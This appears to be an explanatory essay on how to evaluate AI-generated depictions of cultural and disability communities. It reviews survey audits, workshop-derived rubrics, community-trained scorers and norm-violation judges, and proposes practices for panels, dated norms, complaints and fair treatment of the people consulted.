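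Pourdavood suggests that a constitution written within the culture that dominates the training data may reinforce that culture's biases. The experiment can't establish this because it included no comparable model trained without a constitution. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave nearly the same answers as Sonnet, but Anthropic trained both models by a similar process. Anthropic released both before publishing its January 2026 constitution and has since replaced them.

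Shankar, Vedanta and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared five models with Pew Research Center surveys from India, East Asia and Southeast Asia, covering 12 countries and territories. Instead of taking one answer from a model, they recorded the probability it gave to each option, so a model could match a divided public by dividing its probability in the same way. Their primary tests were two standard measures of the distance between distributions, and they supplemented these with a score for what they call representativeness. For a question with N answers in order, the score is

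score = 1 − W / (N − 1)

where W is the least movement of probability, counted in steps along the scale, that would turn the model's distribution into the public's. They average the score over all questions, and 1 is a perfect match.

Shankar and colleagues present mixed evidence for their conclusion that models which represent public opinion well in general do worse on religion. GPT-4o-Mini scored 95.2 per cent on non-religious questions and 90.2 per cent on religious ones, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 94.6 and 89.9. But in their breakdown by topic, GPT-4o-Mini did worse on demographic questions (88.8) than on religious ones. The two primary distance measures hardly changed between the two sets of questions, and for Gemini both showed a slightly closer match on religion.

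A model can also score highly when its prediction leaves out a minority's view. Suppose 970 people call a style of painting "very respectful" and 30 villagers choose the opposite end of a four-point scale. If a model gives all its probability to "very respectful", 3 per cent of that probability would have to move three steps to match the responses, so W is 0.09 and the score is 97 per cent.

Differences between groups were clearer in a test of stereotypes about religious communities in India. The researchers gave models pairs of scenarios, one flattering and one unflattering, and asked which was more plausible. GPT-4o-Mini tended to choose the unflattering scenario for Shia and Sunni Muslims, Jains and Parsis, and the flattering one for Hindus, Sikhs and Christians. Sikhs and Christians are minorities in India, so the model didn't favour only the Hindu majority. The models tested date from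 2024 and 2025, so the ranking of groups may have changed.

The stereotype test comes closer to measuring depiction than the opinion surveys do. A model could answer every survey question as Peruvians do and still draw each highland villager with lowered eyes and a mountain behind her, because people's views on divorce or the army don't determine how they want to be depicted. National surveys also mostly record the views of people outside any given small group. The audits are more useful as a warning about using models to judge depictions. If a model's values are much closer to Germany's than to Pakistan's, a developer should check with Pakistanis before relying on its judgment of whether a picture of a Pakistani bazaar is respectful.

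### What a checklist misses

Qadri and colleagues think that asking Pakistanis to score a depiction out of five would miss most of what the raters know. They call for "thick" evaluation instead, a term they take from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's discussion of a wink. A thin description reports that someone closed one eye, while a thick one explains whether the person was flirting, conspiring or making fun of someone else's wink. Many tests of cultural images are thin because they compare an image with a reference photograph or collect ratings from anonymous workers who may not know the culture.

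In their South Asian workshops, participants judged images in five ways, which also suggest questions about the teacher's picture:

| Dimension | Example from the workshops | Question about the Andean villager |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrectness | A famous tower with the wrong shape | Is this the hat of her district? |
| Missingness | No beaches, post offices or railway stations in pictures of Sri Lanka | Does the village ever have a school or a road? |
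| Specificity | Saris that looked northern, not Marathi | Could this be any village in the Andes? |
| Coherence | People boating at a gurdwara, a Sikh place of worship | Would she wear these clothes to dig potatoes? |
| Connotation | A beard on every Pakistani man | What do her lowered eyes suggest? |

A checklist works well for the first row but badly for the last. Some participants sensed that an image was wrong but could only say that it had "a vibe". Others disagreed about what a good image was for. One Pakistani participant said that ambassadors would want the best pictures of the country, while the people in the room wanted stray cats and electricity poles. On a five-point scale, that disagreement would have appeared only as a difference in scores, without the reason for it.

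Discussion also gave participants knowledge they lacked and needed to judge pictures of each other's new year. One participant from Skardu, in the mountains of northern Pakistan, described ten days of celebrations for the festival of Nauroz, with contests in which people crack eggs. Another had never heard of Nauroz in Lahore or Karachi.

In a group discussion, a confident speaker can persuade people who would otherwise have dissented. Qadri and colleagues partly guarded against this by asking participants to comment on images individually before the workshop. Anyone who adopts the method should keep those first comments and compare them with later ones to see who changed their mind.

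The more practical objection is that a company that releases several models a year is unlikely to hold a four-hour workshop for every culture each time, and would struggle to compare results from different workshops. Qadri and colleagues accept that their method scales badly, and they want thick and thin evaluation to complement each other. A sensible division is to use discussion to find out what matters to people, then repeat only the checks that don't depend on interpretation.

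### Turning workshops into a rubric

In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) tried a version of this with ten blind or partially sighted people in Britain, nine people from Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala. The researchers chose two objects for each community. The British group's included a guide cane, and the Keralan group's included a snake boat, which is used in festival races. In hour-long online workshops, participants said whether each of 10 or 16 images was fit to show the public, then listed what a good depiction needed.

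The researchers turned the answers into a rubric of yes-or-no criteria for each object. A guide cane, for example, must have white sections and a tip, and must not look like a wooden walking stick. An image passed only if it met every criterion. They then generated 50 new images of each object, and a researcher and GPT-4o separately judged them using the rubrics.

Participants knew things that GPT-4o got wrong. When the researchers asked it to write a rubric for a braille notetaker, it required a display for visual feedback, which a blind user cannot see. Participants also had preferences that photographs could not have revealed. Notetakers come with ordinary or braille keyboards, but blind participants wanted pictures to show braille keyboards, partly to support their case for public spending on accessible technology.

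The participants disagreed over a third of the workshop images. Johnson and colleagues left heavily disputed features, such as red reflective tape on a cane, out of the rubrics. They acknowledge that this could reproduce the dominant view. Leaving these features out also means that a rubric gives the least guidance on disputed features, where people applying a rule about respect most need it. An Andean rubric made this way would probably include the shape of a hat and omit whether the sitter should look at the viewer.

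GPT-4o agreed with the researcher on 78 to 88 per cent of images, depending on the object. That sounds high, but most images failed, so a judge could score well by rejecting everything:

| Object | Images the researcher passed | GPT-4o's agreement | Agreement if a judge rejected every image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 84% | 60% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 82% | 92% |
| Pallanguzhi (board game) | 18% | 78% | 82% |
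| Mridangam (drum) | 10% | 84% | 90% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 88% | 88% |
| Snake boat | 0% | 83% | 100% |

The guide cane was the only case in which GPT-4o did better than a judge that rejected every image. It was good at judging colours but poor at judging shapes and arrangements. It agreed with the researcher on 98 per cent of images about whether a cane was white, but on only 39 per cent about whether braille cells were valid. Newer judges may well be more accurate. With any judge, a developer should report agreement separately for images that people accept and images that they reject.

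The 78 to 88 per cent doesn't measure agreement with the workshop participants, because a researcher who had led the workshops applied each rubric to the new images. The rubrics did match the participants' majority verdict on over 80 per cent of the workshop images, but the researchers had built the rubrics from those same verdicts.

### A scorer trained on a community's judgement

Disability organizations in Kenya and the United States took part in a longer project that avoided checklists. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) defines *preferred representation* as the way a community wishes to be portrayed in visual media. Three organizations took part, representing blind and partially sighted people in Kenya, people of short stature in Kenya, and people with dwarfism in the United States. The method has four steps:

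1. Each organization collects 400 real photographs of its community, sorts them under themes such as education or work, and writes a description of each, with labels for the details that matter.
2. The researchers use 100 of the descriptions to generate images with three image models, which gives 300 images per community.
3. One person, the community lead, rates each image from 1 to 5 for how well it represents the community.
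4. The researchers train a small model, the community scorer, to predict those ratings.

The leads gave one overall rating because they found it hard to score separate qualities. The Kenyan lead for blind people would rate an image highly if it showed a pupil using a braille device by hand in a classroom with sighted pupils, even if the device was slightly wrong. Under Johnson and colleagues' all-or-nothing rubric, an image with one badly drawn part would fail. Both approaches are reasonable for different purposes. A shop selling notetakers needs the device to be drawn accurately, while an organization that wants parents to send blind children to school may care more about the classroom.

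The researchers tested the scorers on another 90 to 120 images per community, made from prompts outside the training set. They measured agreement with the lead using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings put every pair of images in the same order and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. Tau was 0.22 for blind and partially sighted people in Kenya, 0.35 for people of short stature in Kenya, and 0.50 for people with dwarfism in the United States. Ignoring ties, the scorer and the lead therefore agreed on the order of about 61%, 68% and 75% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

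Without this training, the same small model scored around zero. The best general-purpose measure reached 0.15, 0.20 and 0.34 in the three communities. The scorers beat it in all three, but the differences were not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The scorers were more clearly useful as filters. The untrained model let through 95 to 100 per cent of the images that leads considered bad, while the scorers let through 20 to 50 per cent. The scorers also kept 69 to 90 per cent of the good images and rejected the rest.

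One lead rated some of the same images again six months later. Agreement with the earlier ratings was 0.54, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The researchers noticed that the lead was often stricter the second time, spotting blindfolds and implausible canes missed in the first round. A scorer trained on the first ratings would have learned the more lenient standard.

The researchers deliberately relied on one rater. They treated the leads as people who had earned, through consultation, the authority to speak for their communities. The lead of the Kenyan organization for blind people, which represents more than 3,000 learners, held a workshop for 16 people and then consulted more than 50 members on visits around the country. That gives the lead a serious claim to speak for the community, but the scorer still learns only the lead's final judgement. If a fifth of the members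 objected to a kind of picture, the ratings would not show their objection.

The word "preferred" also limits what a scorer should judge. A Quechua organization might reasonably fill its library with pictures of shopkeepers, students and dancers. A scorer based on that library could then give a low rating to an accurate picture of a villager working off a debt in 1930. A developer should use historical evidence rather than the scorer to judge depictions of what happened on the estates.

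### Detecting broken norms in conversation

Many depictions are written in chats, where image rubrics and image scorers don't apply. In *Cultural Compass*, Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2026) propose a way to find broken norms in open conversation. They describe each norm by features such as its culture and situation, whether it concerns actions, beliefs or language, and whether law or social pressure enforces it. They also distinguish norms between people, such as when to arrive at a party, from norms users expect an AI system to follow when it talks to them, such as not prying into their finances.

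Their program generates 40 prompts for each norm, varying what the user wants, how the norm comes up and whether the prompt names the country. After a model answers, one AI judge selects the norms relevant to the prompt, and another decides whether the answer breaks them, for instance by encouraging the user to offend a host.

In a demonstration with three older models, Gemini 2 Flash broke norms between people at a rate of 22 per cent when the prompt didn't name the country and 16 per cent when it did. Naming the country doesn't always help, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate rose from 4 to 7 per cent. Cheng and colleagues present the figures as exploratory and had not yet checked the judges against human experts. The approach shares a weakness with SpecEval, the test in which models judged compliance with their developers' rules, because a judge trained on outsiders' books may not flag a depiction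 of a stoic villager.

The two kinds of norm also miss some demeaning depictions. When a teacher in Berlin asks for a paragraph about Andean villagers, the answer can be polite to the teacher and contain no bad advice about village etiquette, yet still demean the villagers. A test of depictions needs another category for norms about how to portray people who are not in the conversation. The judge could then look for a particular fault, such as a description of a villager that gives no date or occupation, because it is more likely to detect that than a lack of respect.

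### When a panel splits in half

Suppose a developer asks 20 people from one highland district, ten who live in the village and ten who have moved to the city, to rate two pictures. One shows a woman in festival dress on a terraced hillside, and the other shows a woman at a market stall.

| | Villagers' average | City residents' average | Average of all 20 | Individual ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
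| Festival dress | 4.6 | 2.1 | 3.35 | Six 5s, four 4s, one 3, nine 2s |
| Market stall | 3.4 | 3.3 | 3.35 | Seven 4s, thirteen 3s |

The two pictures have the same average rating, but only one person on the panel rated the festival picture near that average. A developer who required an average of 3 would accept both pictures and call both mildly satisfactory. That describes the market stall picture well, but the festival picture delighted half the panel and displeased the other half.

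Relying on a single rater would also hide the split. A scorer trained on the ratings of the organization's lead would rate festival dress as excellent if the lead lived in the village, and as poor if the lead had moved to the city. Either way, the scorer could closely match the lead's ratings, and the developer would see a good result. A majority vote would be just as fragile. Ten people rated the picture 4 or 5 and ten did not, so one more panellist would decide the outcome.

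Publishing the two averages side by side takes no extra work, but the developer has to choose the groups before looking at the ratings. Otherwise almost any panel can appear divided. Splitting the ratings of the market stall into the ten highest and the ten lowest, for example, would give averages of 3.7 and 3.0, even though the panel broadly agreed. With small panels, checking whether the same division appears for several pictures also helps, since one large gap could be a coincidence.

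The next step is to ask both halves for their reasons. The city residents might object that schoolbooks always show people from their district in costume. A caption naming the festival and a second picture of a working day could then satisfy nearly everyone. Or they might think that any picture on a terrace makes the district look poor, while the villagers are proud of the terraces, and no caption would resolve that disagreement. The developer would then do better to offer both pictures and explain the disagreement than to look for a compromise that neither half asked for. Group-aware consensus would rule out the festival picture as a shared default if the software recognized the two halves as groups, but it wouldn't determine what to offer instead.

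### Dating a norm and setting a review

The panel's answer records the views of 20 people at one time, and a rule based on it should include that limit. Each norm should be labeled with both the period depicted and the date when people expressed the view. What villagers prefer in 2026 for pictures of the present is weak evidence about clothes in 1930. Developers can't rely on the model to supply the dates either. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) compares models with World Values Survey data and concludes that the models represent differences between countries more reliably than cultural change within a country.

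For the festival picture, an entry in the rule might look like this, with invented details:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Norm | For daily life, show working clothes. Use festival dress when the request or the caption mentions a festival |
| Period shown | The 2020s |
| Source | Panel of 20 people from the district, March 2026, in Quechua and Spanish |
| Dissent | Four villagers wanted festival dress in every picture, because visitors otherwise overlook the district's weaving |
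| Not consulted | People under 18 and families who have moved abroad |
| Review | March 2028, or earlier if someone produces relevant evidence |

The line on dissent gives the minority's size and its reason. If the weavers' cooperative later makes the same argument, the reviewer will recognize it, and a developer with a request about weaving can already see that the general norm may not fit. Without the line, the rule would present a majority's preference as the whole district's.

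The two-year review interval is a judgement, and the right interval depends on the subject. Clothes, shops and slang change quickly, so norms about them need frequent review. The spelling of a village's name may not need review until the village changes it. A review date is useful mainly because someone then has to check the norm even if nobody has complained.

At the review, the panel should rate some old pictures along with new ones. If ratings fall only for the new pictures, the image model has probably become worse at depicting the district. If they fall for the old pictures too, the panel has changed, and the developer has to find out how. The Kenyan lead who became stricter had mostly noticed more errors, and in a case like that the developer needs a better scorer. The developer should change the rule only if the panel's norm has changed, so that it now dislikes a kind of picture it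 once liked.

### Complaints and evidence

People who never join a panel need another way to object. An English form on a company's website would exclude many Quechua speakers. A developer could accept complaints in Quechua and Spanish, by telephone or in writing, and through local organizations that forward them. The developer should say who decides each complaint, by when, and what the complainant can do after a rejection.

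The developer should first ask whether a complaint concerns accuracy, respect or entitlement. A photograph can settle a complaint about accuracy, such as one about the wrong hat. If the complaint is about respect, the developer should ask other members of the group for their views, including some who may like the picture. A complaint about entitlement may lead the developer to license a community's own pictures or avoid depicting a subject.

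The number of complaints should not decide the outcome. Ten thousand people who had never visited the district could organize a campaign against a picture, while one weaver might be the only person to notice that the machine had copied her family's design. It is more useful to decide beforehand what each kind of evidence can change:

| New evidence | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| A court file shows that a caption is false | Correct the caption at once, without a vote |
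| A people's recognized body adopts a new name | Change the name for present-day texts, and keep the old one in quotations |
| One member reports that a word is an insult | Ask other members, and use a neutral word meanwhile |
| A panel splits along the same line for picture after picture | Replace the single default with two described options |
| A national survey favours the present rule | Change nothing, unless the survey reports the depicted group separately |
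| An automatic judge and the panel drift apart | Retest or replace the judge before touching the rule |

Deciding early what evidence would count against the rule also protects the developer from its own bias. A company that likes its rule can always find a reason to dismiss the latest objection, but this is harder once it has publicly said that such evidence would count. The developer should keep old versions of the rule available with their dates, so that a teacher can find out why last year's handout used a different word.

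### What consultation costs the people consulted

All this takes a lot of work from people who didn't ask for an AI system to depict them. Qadri and colleagues' workshops took about 150 hours of participants' time, not counting the time they spent judging images beforehand. The disability organizations spent three to four months on the scorer project, during which each collected and described 400 photographs, and they received financial support. Johnson and colleagues paid participants £75 in Britain and 500 rupees, less than £5, in India. Local wages may explain much of the difference, but the same company benefits from a better image model in both places.

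Payment doesn't remove every risk. Johnson and colleagues warn that participation can become exploitation if researchers misuse the results, and that better tests may not lead to better pictures for the people who helped. A library of photographs adds another risk because it shows real people, some of them children, and developers could use it to train systems that the community would never have approved. In *Terms of Care* (2026), three disability communities wrote their own licences for their image collections, choosing terms from a modular template. A Quechua organization could similarly license its photographs for testing but not for advertising, though the licence would help only if the organization could afford to enforce it.

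Repeated requests may be the largest burden on an organization's members. If five developers each asked for a separate library, members would have to describe 2,000 photographs in total. Developers could instead pay jointly for one library and one panel, with the organization controlling access. They could also save members' time for questions only members can answer, such as whether a pose embarrasses them. A historian can use dated photographs to check which hats people wore in 1930.

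Surveys can help developers choose which subjects to discuss with a community. When van Liemt and colleagues asked people in 13 countries which three parts of their identity mattered most to their culture, 48 per cent included religion or tradition, the most common choice. About two thirds of those people also considered it a sensitive subject for AI to depict. A developer who can hold only one consultation in a district might therefore begin with ceremonies. National figures may not apply to a particular village, so the developer should first ask residents which subjects they want to discuss, and residents should be free to decline to take part.

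Johnson and colleagues suggest a quicker first step, in which a model drafts a rubric and members correct it. If they find little wrong, a long workshop is unnecessary. This would have worked fairly well for the Kasavu saree, where the model's draft largely matched the participants', and badly for the braille notetaker. But people who receive a draft tend to correct what is on the page and may not think to add what is missing. The developer can reduce that risk by asking members what a good picture needs before showing them the draft.
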